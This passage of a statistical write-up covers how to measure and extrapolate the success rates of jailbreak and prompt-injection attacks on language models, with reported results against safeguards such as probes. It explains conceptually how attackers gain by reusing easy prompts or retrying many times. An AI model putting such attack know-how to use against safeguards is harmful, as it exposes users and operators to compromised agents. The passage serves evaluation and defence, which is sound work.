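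ASR@k is also at least p̄, because extra attempts can't reduce a prompt's chance of success (g(p) ≥ *p*). It equals p̄ when every prompt either always works or never does. An average of 1% is therefore compatible with any ASR@100 from 1% to 63%.

The result applies only when the average is fixed, unlike in Biroli's comparison of narrow and wide spreads, which held the median constant.

### Aggregate risk depends only on the mean

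Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one violation across all the queries in a deployment. Suppose users send *n* queries, each drawn independently from the same population and sent once.

1. A query with success probability *p* produces no violation with probability 1 − p.
2. Before we know which query it is, that chance is the average of 1 − p over the population, or 1 − p̄.
3. The queries are independent, so all *n* are safe with probability (1 − p̄)^n.

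So aggregate risk is **1 − (1 − p̄)^n**, which is 63% after 100 queries on both A and B. Both also have the same expected number of violations, 10,000 per million queries.

ASR@k behaves differently because all *k* attempts use the same prompt. On model B, an attacker who starts with a hard prompt keeps retrying it, whereas in a stream of random queries each attempt has a 1% chance of using one of the ten easy prompts.

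The spread does matter if the list of queries is fixed in advance. Jones and colleagues calculate the aggregate risk of such a list as 1 minus the product of the (1 − pᵢ). If two queries each have p = 0.5, the risk is 75%, but if one always works and the other never does, it is 100%. For a given average, an uneven list always has the higher aggregate risk. Drawing the queries at random cancels this effect, because some lists contain more dangerous queries than others.

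Aggregate risk can also be high even when no single query is dangerous. If every query has a *p* of one in a million, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one violation.

### Why the easiest prompts still matter

Even if only the mean matters for aggregate risk, the easy-prompt tail is still important, partly because it makes the mean hard to measure. Suppose an evaluator picks 50 of the 1,000 prompts at random and makes enough attempts to learn each prompt's *p* exactly. On model A, the estimated mean is 1%. On model B, no sample of 50 gives an estimate close to 1%. About 60% of samples contain none of the ten easy prompts and give an estimate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true value. Another 32% contain exactly one and give 1.9%, almost twice the true value.

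An evaluator who got the most common result would estimate the aggregate risk of 100 queries at about 10% instead of 63%. The sample would need about 260 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten easy prompts.

The best design for estimating the mean success rate uses many prompts with few attempts each, although it provides less information about any single prompt. With a budget of 5,000 attempts, choosing a random prompt for each attempt gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points on either model. Making 100 attempts on each of 50 random prompts gives the same standard error on model A, but 1.3 points on model B, which is larger than the mean.

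The other problem is that attackers choose their prompts and reuse the ones that work. An attacker who sends random prompts, once each, until one succeeds needs 100 attempts on average against either model. If the attacker then sends the successful prompt again, it has a 1% chance of working on model A. On model B, there is a 90.1% chance that the first success came from one of the ten easy prompts, so the prompt works again with probability 0.901 × 0.901 + 0.099 × 0.001, or about 81%.

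### Matching the measure to the threat

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify a threat model before comparing success rates. It should state what counts as success, how the attacker's goals are distributed, and what resources and information the attacker has. For models A and B, changing the threat model changes which one looks worse:

| Threat | Measure | Model A | Model B |
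|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users send 100 random queries, once each | Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |
| An attacker with one goal makes 100 attempts | ASR@100 | 63% | 10% |
| An attacker who wants any success tries 100 random prompts, once each | Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |
| An attacker who knows the best prompt sends it once | Worst-prompt risk | 1% | 90% |
| 1,000 people each send the best prompt once | 1,000 × worst-prompt risk | 10 successes | 901 successes |

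To estimate the mean for ordinary users, evaluators have to sample queries like the ones those users send. A benchmark of harmful requests gives the wrong mean for everyday traffic, even if they measure every *p* perfectly.

For an attacker with one goal, ASR@k is an average over the goals that attacker might have. If the concern is a single request, such as help with a particular weapon, the relevant number is the chance that this request succeeds within *k* attempts. A low ASR@k across a thousand other requests is only weak evidence that this chance is low.

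An attacker who will accept any success should switch to another prompt after a failure. On model B, spreading 100 attempts over random prompts gives a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% for making all 100 on one random prompt.

Sharing matters most when an attack can reach many people without further work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while doing a task for its user. Anthropic writes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise every agent that summarizes it. Strictly, that is true only if the email's *p* is 100%. At 90%, it would compromise about 900 agents, and at 1%, about ten.

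Anthropic also argues that real attackers rarely get many attempts, because they don't know the details of the target system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a good reason to focus on small *k* when the attacker has to develop the attack on the live target. It is less reassuring when the attacker can develop the attack elsewhere, because they then arrive with a prompt from the easy tail and may need only one attempt. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still worked on some later models without additional safeguards.

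Researchers can also compare different threats by accident, when they give one method more attempts than another. In another case that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize, a study gave jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but gave the unaltered requests only one. For Llama 2 7B, it reported success rates of 88% for the best jailbreak and 31% for the unaltered requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded, although they used a different judge.

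### Quantiles and the average of the worst prompts

The mean can be low even when a few prompts are dangerous, while the maximum depends on a single prompt and tends to rise as the evaluator tests more prompts. Two other kinds of summary fall between them. A quantile is the *p* that a chosen share of prompts exceeds. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average *p* of the worst few percent of prompts.

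| Summary of *p* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95th percentile | 1% | 0.1% |
| 99.5th percentile | 1% | 90.1% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1% | 18% |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1% | 90.1% |

At the 95th percentile, model B looks ten times safer than model A, because a quantile doesn't reflect how high the risk is beyond it. The average of the worst 5% accounts for this risk, since it includes all ten easy prompts. Averaging over all prompts instead gives the mean, and averaging over only the single worst prompt gives worst-prompt risk. Concentration, the share of violations from the top 1% of prompts, is the average of the worst 1% multiplied by 0.01 and divided by the mean.

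Measuring risk on the worst prompts, like measuring concentration, picks out some prompts that succeeded often only by chance. Choosing the worst prompts with one set of attempts and measuring their success rates with another avoids this problem.

Jones and colleagues use quantiles to forecast worst-prompt risk. They also define behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose *p* is above some threshold. Its weakness is that changing the threshold can reverse a comparison between models. With a threshold of 50%, the behaviour frequency is 0 for model A and 1% for model B, but with a threshold of 0.5%, it is 100% for A and still 1% for B.

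### Blocking prompts and capping attempts

A developer who finds the ten worst prompts can block them. Another option is to limit how many attempts each user gets, here to ten. The next table gives the effect of each defence, counting a blocked prompt as having p = 0:

| Measure | A | A, ten blocked | A, capped | B | B, ten blocked | B, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users send one random query each | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 9.4% | 63% |
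| One attacker with one goal makes up to 100 attempts | 63% | 63% | 9.6% | 10% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| One attacker tries up to 100 random prompts | 63% | 63% | 9.6% | 63% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| Worst-prompt risk | 1% | 1% | 1% | 90.1% | 0.1% | 90.1% |

Blocking ten prompts barely helps on model A, where no prompt is worse than the others. On model B, it removes 90% of expected violations and nearly all of the worst-prompt risk, but ASR@100 falls by only one percentage point because the blocked prompts are 1% of the goals an attacker might have, and the other 990 are as easy to break as before.

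A cap on attempts protects model A well against a single attacker. It does not stop a shared prompt that works on the first attempt, or help ordinary users who would never have reached the limit.

Both defences are weaker in practice than in the table. An attacker with ten accounts can still make 100 attempts. A developer has to find the dangerous prompts before blocking them, and a random sample of 50 would usually miss them. If the developer blocks only one exact text, the attacker can also reword it, and *p* can vary enormously between wordings.

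### What developers publish

A system card is a report that a developer releases with a model, describing its capabilities and safety tests. Many of the results in these cards are averages. For example, Anthropic sent 61 malicious requests to Mythos 5.1 in its coding tool, ten times each, and reported a refusal rate of 90.3%, so the mean chance of not refusing was 9.7%. The published table gives only the average, so readers can't tell what share of the requests got past the model at least once in ten attempts. The limits derived above put that share between 9.7%, if about six requests worked every time, and 64%, if all 61 were equally likely to work. The ten results for each request would show the exact share.

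Success rates at several values of *k* can show whether some cases are harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Anthropic model, from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt on every case had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate at 100 attempts would be about 99%, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

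A newer version of the benchmark has 37 scenarios, each with a task for the agent and something the attacker wants it to do. It uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports success rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% at one, ten and 15 attempts. These rates are based on five successes in 7,124 runs, too few to estimate how success is spread. The older Fable 5 had rates of 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. If every attempt had the same 0.6% chance of success, the rate at 15 attempts would be about 8.6% rather than 6.5%, so Fable 5's successes were somewhat concentrated. Although Fable 5.1's overall rate at 15 attempts was 1.0%, it was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

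Anthropic's most informative results give the share of successful attempts alongside the number of scenarios with at least one success. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, a safeguard that checks incoming content for hidden instructions. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

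| Model | Attacker | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Scenarios broken, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Earlier | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31, 18 |
| Opus 5 | Earlier | 2.68%, 0.39% | 27, 11 |
| Fable 5.1 | Stronger | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38, 36 |
| Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93%, 18.21% | 40, 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Stronger | 19.47%, 15.76% | 36, 35 |

Against Opus 5, probes cut the stronger attacker's successful attempts by 80%, but the attacker still broke every scenario it had broken without them. The probes are valuable if attackers get one attempt, but nearly useless in this test if they get 200. The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. With probes, Fable 5.1 has a lower share of successful attempts than Sonnet 5 but one more broken scenario, although a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

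A reader can recover ASR@1 and ASR@200 from a row of this table, but not worst-prompt risk. In the first row, 9.26% of 8,000 attempts is about 740 successes, across 31 scenarios. If these were spread evenly, the success rate in each of the 31 would be about 12%. But it is also possible that every attempt succeeded in three scenarios and about five succeeded in each of the other 28. The highest success rate could therefore be anything from about 12% to 100%. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would settle this and let readers estimate ASR@k for any *k* up to 200.

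These rates also describe a whole product, not just one model. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Anthropic found no successful attacks among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

When successes are very rare, a reader can sometimes work out the rate for every scenario. In 14 computer-use scenarios, again with 200 attempts per scenario and no probes, Fable 5.1 had two successes in two different scenarios, so its highest observed rate was 0.5%. Opus 5 had five successes, all in one scenario, so its highest observed rate was 2.5%. Fable 5.1 did better on the average and the worst case, while Opus 5 had fewer broken scenarios. Anthropic notes that the difference in averages is too small to distinguish from noise.

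When no attack succeeds in a test, the result limits the average risk much more tightly than the worst case. With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. If attempts are independent, those 1,100 failed attacks put a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the average *p* across the environments. For any one environment, the ten failed attacks put the upper limit at 26%.

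Reporting practice varies between cards and between companies. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. In a screen-operated system without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. VentureBeat later described the card for Opus 4.8 as unusual in separating prompt-injection results by type of task. That card reported a success rate of 7.03% per attempt in coding, and 2.09% with safeguards. Without a matching count of scenarios, those two rates give only the mean and wide limits on ASR@k.

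Some statements about the worst case include no rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. To derive an upper limit on worst-prompt risk from that statement, a reader would need to know how many prompts the testers used, how they chose them and how many times they tried each one.

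## Estimating success over many attempts from a few

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly on 159 prompts takes 159,000 responses, and a judge has to mark every one. The evaluator has to repeat this for each new model or attack. An evaluator who can make only 100 attempts per prompt has to predict ASR@1,000 from those. Below, *r* is the number of attempts the evaluator makes on a prompt, *s* is the number that succeed, and *k* is the much larger number of attempts the prediction is for.

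### Inserting the observed rates

The simplest method puts the observed rate s/r in place of *p* in the single-prompt formula and averages over prompts:

predicted ASR@k = average of 1 − (1 − s/r)^k

If a prompt has no successes in 100 attempts, its observed rate is 0, and its predicted chance of success stays at 0 however large *k* is. Such a prompt could easily have a *p* of 0.001, in which case it would probably succeed within 1,000 attempts. The table shows how far the average prediction from 100 attempts falls short:

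| True *p* | True chance of success within 1,000 attempts | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

A prompt that succeeds even once in 100 attempts has a predicted chance above 99.9% of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The predicted ASR@1,000 is therefore almost exactly the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in the first 100 attempts, which amounts to assuming that no other prompts would succeed in the next 900.

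Prompts with some successes add to the bias. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, so by Jensen's inequality, random error in the observed success rate lowers the average prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues confirm the bias in simulations.

### Counting selections of attempts

The combinatorial estimator, which comes from research on code generation, avoids this bias:

estimated chance of success within *k* attempts = 1 − C(r − s, k)/C(r, k)

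C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *r* attempts, and C(r − s, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. The estimate is the fraction of all possible selections that include at least one success. For example, if one of 100 attempts succeeds, a tenth of all selections of ten attempts include that success, so the estimate for k = 10 is 10%.

The estimator is correct on average if the attempts are independent and the evaluator fixes their number in advance. But it needs *r* to be at least *k*, so it cannot estimate ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts.

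The estimator is also biased if the evaluator stops at the first success, as Hughes and colleagues did. At k = 1, the estimate is then one divided by the number of attempts made. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the estimate averages 4.7%, because a lucky early success ends the run. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution of waiting times to such data.

### Extending a straight line

The power law of Hughes and colleagues, −log(ASR@k) ≈ a·k^(−b), becomes a straight line on a plot of log(−log(ASR@k)) against log k. An evaluator can fit this line to the first r attempts and extend it to larger k.

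Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize this approach in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. (Pass@k is ASR@k when success means solving a problem.) Ordinary regression assumes that the points' errors are independent and similar in size, but here they are neither. For a single prompt, the same count *s* determines the estimate at every *k*, so the points rise and fall together. The size of the error also varies with *k*. With 100 attempts on a prompt with p = 0.01, the standard deviation of the combinatorial estimate is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100.

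A deeper problem is that a power law may appear only at large *k*. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which the unbroken share is the sum of two power laws, a large one that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. If the unbroken share is 0.9·k^(−0.8) + 0.05·k^(−0.1), a power law drawn through its values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that 0.5% of prompts will be unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.0%.

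Kazdan and colleagues also report that regression often predicts success rates above 100%. This criticism applies to the formula in their paper, which fits a straight line to log(ASR@k), but not to the curve Hughes and colleagues used, e^(−a·k^(−b)), which can't exceed 100%. The difference is large for the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the running example in earlier sections. When fitted to the exact ASRs at 10 and 100 attempts, the first formula predicts an ASR@1,000 of 133% and the second predicts 90.1%, while the true value is 89.4%. The comparison by Kazdan and colleagues therefore probably makes regression look worse than it is in the form Hughes and colleagues used.

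### Fitting a distribution to the observed rates

Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of *p* and calculate the curve from it. Their method has three steps:

1. Set the largest possible *p* slightly above the highest observed rate, by multiplying that rate by (r + 1)/r.
2. Divide the range of *p* into bins. The lowest bin holds all the prompts whose *p* is too small to measure.
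3. Choose the α and β that maximize Σ Nⱼ·log Aⱼ, where Nⱼ is the number of prompts whose observed rate falls in bin *j* and Aⱼ is the probability that the distribution gives to that bin.

On synthetic data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of regression. Regression needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to be as accurate.

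Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers. In the later one, Kazdan and colleagues criticise the earlier method, finding that its first step has no sound statistical basis and that the binning puts too much weight near zero. When they simulated 10,000 prompts with *p* uniform between 0 and 1, and 100 attempts on each, the fitted curve was visibly skewed towards low values. On real data, the method consistently underestimated success at large *k*. The papers' results are compatible, because Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well the method recovers the exponent, while Kazdan and colleagues tested its predictions of the success rate.

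### The beta-binomial likelihood

Kazdan and colleagues drop the bins and work with the counts directly. If *p* follows a Beta distribution across prompts, the probability of *s* successes in *r* attempts on a random prompt is

P(s) = C(r, s) × B(s + α, r − s + β)/B(α, β)

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the prompts, finds the α and β that make the product largest, and calculates ASR@k from the fitted distribution.

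The formula accounts for chance in each prompt's success count. If α = 0.4 and β = 4, a random prompt has a 26% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. Such a prompt still has about a 60% chance of at least one success in the next 900. Using its observed success rate of zero would put that chance at 0%. The number of attempts can also differ between prompts.

Schaeffer and colleagues needed a third parameter, the largest possible *p*, to fit their histograms. Kazdan and colleagues later worked out how to include it in the likelihood but found that it did not improve predictions. This makes sense when predicting success at large *k*, which depends mostly on prompts with *p* near zero.

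The weakness is the assumption that success rates across prompts follow a Beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of prompts, more attempts bring the estimates closer to the best-fitting Beta distribution. If the true distribution has another shape, the prediction can remain wrong however many attempts the evaluator makes.

### Spending more attempts on harder prompts

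Whether an easy prompt has a *p* of 0.25 or 0.75 makes almost no difference to ASR@1,000. Kazdan and colleagues therefore choose each attempt as follows:

1. Find the prompts with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, pick the one with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random.
3. Make one attempt on it, update the counts and repeat.

A prompt that succeeds once gets no more attempts until every other prompt has also succeeded. The beta-binomial fit is still valid because the choice of which prompt to try next depends only on earlier results.

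Kazdan and colleagues support the scheme with a calculation for the simpler method of inserting observed rates. If the evaluator knew every *p* and could make many attempts, the best number of attempts on each prompt would be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). That number peaks at p = 1/(2k), or 1 in 2,000 when k = 1,000. A prompt with p = 0.01 should then get about 1/3,000 as many attempts as one with p = 0.0005. They conjecture that the scheme helps the beta-binomial fit in a similar way, but they haven't proved it.

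In one simulation, they drew *p* uniformly for 64 prompts and predicted ASR@1,000 from only 256 attempts in total. Converted to typical errors in percentage points, the results were:

| Method | Equal attempts | More attempts on harder prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Binned fit | 17 | 5 |

The uniform distribution is a Beta distribution, so this test favours the beta-binomial. Most of the improvement comes from the better fit rather than from the choice of prompts. The scheme helps most when there are a few hard prompts among many easy ones. If most prompts are hard, it spreads the attempts almost evenly anyway.

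Kazdan and colleagues also tested the full method on the jailbreaking data of Hughes and colleagues and on mathematics and coding problems. Its predictions were the closest to the measured values across models and datasets. But the rival methods used equal attempts, and Kazdan and colleagues say it is difficult to isolate the benefit of the sampling scheme on these data.

### SABER

SABER, the estimator of Feng and colleagues, also fits α and β with the beta-binomial likelihood. Its preferred version then uses only α, together with the success rate measured at *r* attempts:

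predicted ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@r) × (r/k)^α

This follows from the power law for the unbroken share. Dividing its value at *k* by its value at *r* cancels the constant and leaves (r/k)^α.

Suppose ASR@100 is 73% and α is 0.4:

- The unbroken share after 100 attempts is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.
- Ten times as many attempts multiply it by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.398.
- The unbroken share after 1,000 attempts is 0.27 × 0.398, or about 0.107.
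- The predicted ASR@1,000 is therefore about 89%.

The prediction would be 86% with α = 0.3 and 91% with α = 0.5. Feng and colleagues use the uncertainty in α in this way to calculate a confidence interval. The interval is calculated as if the measured ASR@r were exact and the Beta distribution were correct, so it is too narrow if the requests are a sample from a larger population. With 159 requests, an ASR@100 of 73% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

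Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination to measure the true ASR@1,000, then drew 100 of those attempts at random and predicted it from them. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for inserting the observed rates. The table gives the six results with the HarmBench classifier as judge:

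| Attack | Model | Measured ASR@1,000 | Observed rates inserted | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suffix generator | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Trained suffix generator | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random letter changes | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model | GPT-4.1 mini | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
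| Rewriting by a reasoning model | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The baseline in effect assumes that success stops rising after 100 attempts, so almost any sensible extrapolation would beat it. SABER's accuracy is still useful. Its largest error was 6 points, for random letter changes against GPT-4.1 mini with the other judge.

Errors in percentage points also look small when success is near 100%. In the last row of the table, SABER is off by 2.3 points, but it predicts that 3.6% of requests will remain unbroken when the true figure is 1.3%. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know how many requests are still safe after 1,000 attempts.

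More attempts per request improved the predictions. For ASR@1,000, the mean error fell from 2.3 points with 50 attempts to 1.3 with 200. The error rose when there were fewer requests. With 100 attempts each, it was 1.7 points for all 159 requests, 2.1 for 80 and 2.9 for 40. Feng and colleagues have released SABER as a Python package that needs only the number of successes and attempts for each request.

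### When the weaker attack overtakes

Feng and colleagues found that the better of two attacks at one attempt may not be the better one at 15. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the trained suffix generator had the higher ASR@1. Random letter changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The fitted Beta distributions show why:

| Attempts | Suffix generator (α = 0.16, β = 0.44) | Letter changes (α = 0.37, β = 2.14) |
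|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

The suffix generator works nearly every time on some requests and almost never on many others. Letter changes succeed reliably on fewer requests but leave fewer with a *p* very close to zero, so repetition helps them more. Comparing attacks at one attempt could therefore give the wrong answer about which is the greater threat when an attacker keeps trying.

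Feng and colleagues also rearrange SABER's formula to estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a target success rate τ:

k = r × [(1 − ASR@r)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

If ASR@100 is 73%, reaching 95% takes about 820 attempts when α = 0.8, about 6,800 when α = 0.4 and about 460,000 when α = 0.2. ASR therefore rises faster when α is larger, although Feng and colleagues write that the number of attempts can be surprisingly modest when α is small.

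### How far to trust an extrapolation

Suppose an evaluator knows only that ASR@100 is exactly 73% and assumes nothing about the distribution of *p*. ASR@1,000 could then be anything from 73%, if the other 27% of requests can never succeed, to 99.9998%, if every request has the same *p*. The general limits, from *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, are

(1 − ASR@r)^(k/r) ≤ unbroken share after *k* attempts ≤ 1 − ASR@r

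The number of successes on each prompt narrows this range, but usually not to a single value. With *r* attempts per prompt, the chance of each possible count is the average over prompts of a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *r*. We can therefore estimate the averages of *p*, *p*², up to *p*^*r* from the counts. When *k* > *r*, ASR@*k* also depends on the averages of higher powers, up to *p*^*k*. Adding prompts makes the estimates of the first *r* averages more precise, but doesn't let us estimate the higher ones.

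*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* illustrates this with two populations of prompts. In the first, *p* is uniform between 0 and 1. In the second, *p* takes finitely many values, chosen so that the success counts from 64 attempts per prompt have the same distribution as in the first. Testing more prompts at 64 attempts each therefore could not distinguish the two, however many were tested. But the share of prompts still unbroken after *k* attempts eventually falls exponentially in the second population and only as 1/(*k* + 1) in the first.

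How much this matters depends on the data. The paper used results from Brown and colleagues, which include 10,000 attempts per problem. It calculated what an evaluator could conclude from unlimited problems but only a few attempts at each. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600 across four combinations of model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty for the two models tested on MATH was only about 3%. These are mathematics and coding problems, so the figures may not apply to jailbreaks.

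Fitting a Beta distribution gives a single estimate even when the data are consistent with many. On the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, one problem had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 and every other problem had a rate above 20%. No Beta distribution represents one isolated hard problem well, and the fit understated the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. The true share was about 0.2%, so the error in the overall success rate was tiny. But the isolated case could be the one that matters to a developer worried about one particularly harmful request.

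For jailbreaks, the Beta distribution is a reasonable approximation over a limited range. It passed Feng and colleagues' statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations, and SABER's predictions were fairly accurate even in the other three. SABER's average prediction was too low in nine combinations and too high in two, and Feng and colleagues don't know why. A local exponent that rises with *k*, as Biroli found in runs of 10,000 attempts, would produce this bias toward low predictions. On his 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the exponent at its value for 100 attempts would make the predicted unbroken share about a third too high at 1,000 attempts and double the true share at 3,000.

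The choice of assumption also affects how to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. For a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 and 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues calculate that the estimate of α is most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. This design is best only if the Beta assumption is right. Ten attempts per request reveal very little about the shape of the distribution near zero, so an evaluator who doubts the assumption should use fewer requests and make more attempts on each.

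An evaluator with 100 attempts per request can partly check the method by fitting the distribution to ten attempts per request and comparing the predicted ASR@100 with the measured one. If the prediction is bad, that is a good reason not to extrapolate to 1,000 attempts. Close agreement is only mildly reassuring, because requests with a *p* of around 1 in 1,000 have little effect on ASR@100 but a large effect on ASR@1,000.

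The published tests support extrapolating about tenfold, with errors of a few percentage points in the success rate. Companies that serve billions of queries may need to extrapolate much further. Kazdan and colleagues note that these companies can also run far more attempts, which might make fitting a power law more practical. Their data stop at 10,000 attempts per prompt, so they could not check their predictions for prompts with a *p* below 1 in 10,000.

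## Measuring very small success probabilities

An evaluator can try to measure a *p* of 1 in 10,000 or less directly, one prompt at a time, instead of extrapolating. The obvious way is to sample many responses to the prompt and count the harmful ones, but the number of samples needed becomes very large as *p* falls.

### The cost of plain sampling

Suppose the evaluator samples N responses and estimates *p* as the share that are harmful. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(pN) when *p* is small. Since pN is the expected number of harmful responses, accuracy depends on how many of those turn up, however many harmless ones come with them. For p = 0.0001:

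| Responses sampled | Expected harmful responses | Relative error | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10% | effectively 0 |

Estimating a success probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p responses, or a million for a prompt with p = 10^(−4). *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 10^11 for an event with a probability of 10^(−9).

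A single harmful response in 10,000 says little about *p*. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

If none of N responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/N. This comes from setting (1 − p)^N, the chance of N failures in a row, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × log(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, log(1 − p) is approximately −p. After 10,000 failures, the limit is 0.0003. If *p* were that high and a million people each sent the prompt once, about 300 would get a harmful answer. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million takes about three million responses, none of them harmful.

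### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a different distribution, in which harmful ones are common, and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the chance that the target model gives response *x* to the prompt, and Q(x) the chance that a second model, the sampling model, gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge marks the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ P(x)·h(x) = Σ Q(x)·[P(x)/Q(x)]·h(x)

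where the sums run over all possible responses. The second sum is an average over the sampling model's responses, so the evaluator can draw N of them and calculate

**estimate of p = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ)·h(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)**

The weight *w* corrects for sampling from a different model. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely under the sampling model as under the original model counts as a thousandth of a success.

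Take a target model with only three possible responses, a refusal and two harmful answers, and two candidate sampling models:

| Response | Target model | Good sampling model | Weight | Poor sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 | 0.00004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

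The true *p* is 0.0001. With the good sampling model, about 50 of every 100 responses are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate from 100 responses is about 50 × 0.0002/100, or 0.0001. Its relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need a million responses to be as accurate.

The estimate is unbiased because Q cancels out. The sampling model gives a harmful response *x* with probability Q(x), and each occurrence adds P(x)/Q(x), so *x* contributes P(x) on average. The sampling model must have some chance of giving every harmful response that the target model can give. If it can't give some of them, the estimate omits those and is too low on average.

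### When the variance explodes

An unbiased estimator is right on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong. The poor sampling model also gives a harmful answer half the time, but its harmful answers are nearly always A, while the target model's are mostly B. In about 99% of runs of 100 responses, B never appears and the estimate is around 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the other 1%, a single B, with its weight of 0.8, raises the estimate to about 0.008, which is 80 times the true value. The relative error across runs is 800%.

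What makes this dangerous is that the usual run looks fine. Its harmful responses all have the same small weight, and nothing in the data suggests that a more important kind of answer is missing. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights can't prove that the sampling model covers everything. They also split the variance into two parts, which in terms of the relative error gives

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − q)/q + D/q]

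Here *q* is the share of the sampling model's responses that are harmful. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two models spread probability among the harmful responses. In the example, the first term is 1 for both sampling models, while the second term is 0 for the good one and about 6,400 for the poor one. A good sampling model must therefore make harmful responses common and also spread probability among them much as the other model does.

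Long responses make the problem worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If the target model is 5% more likely than the sampling model to produce each token, the weight after 200 tokens is about 17,000.

### Harmful responses to a fixed query

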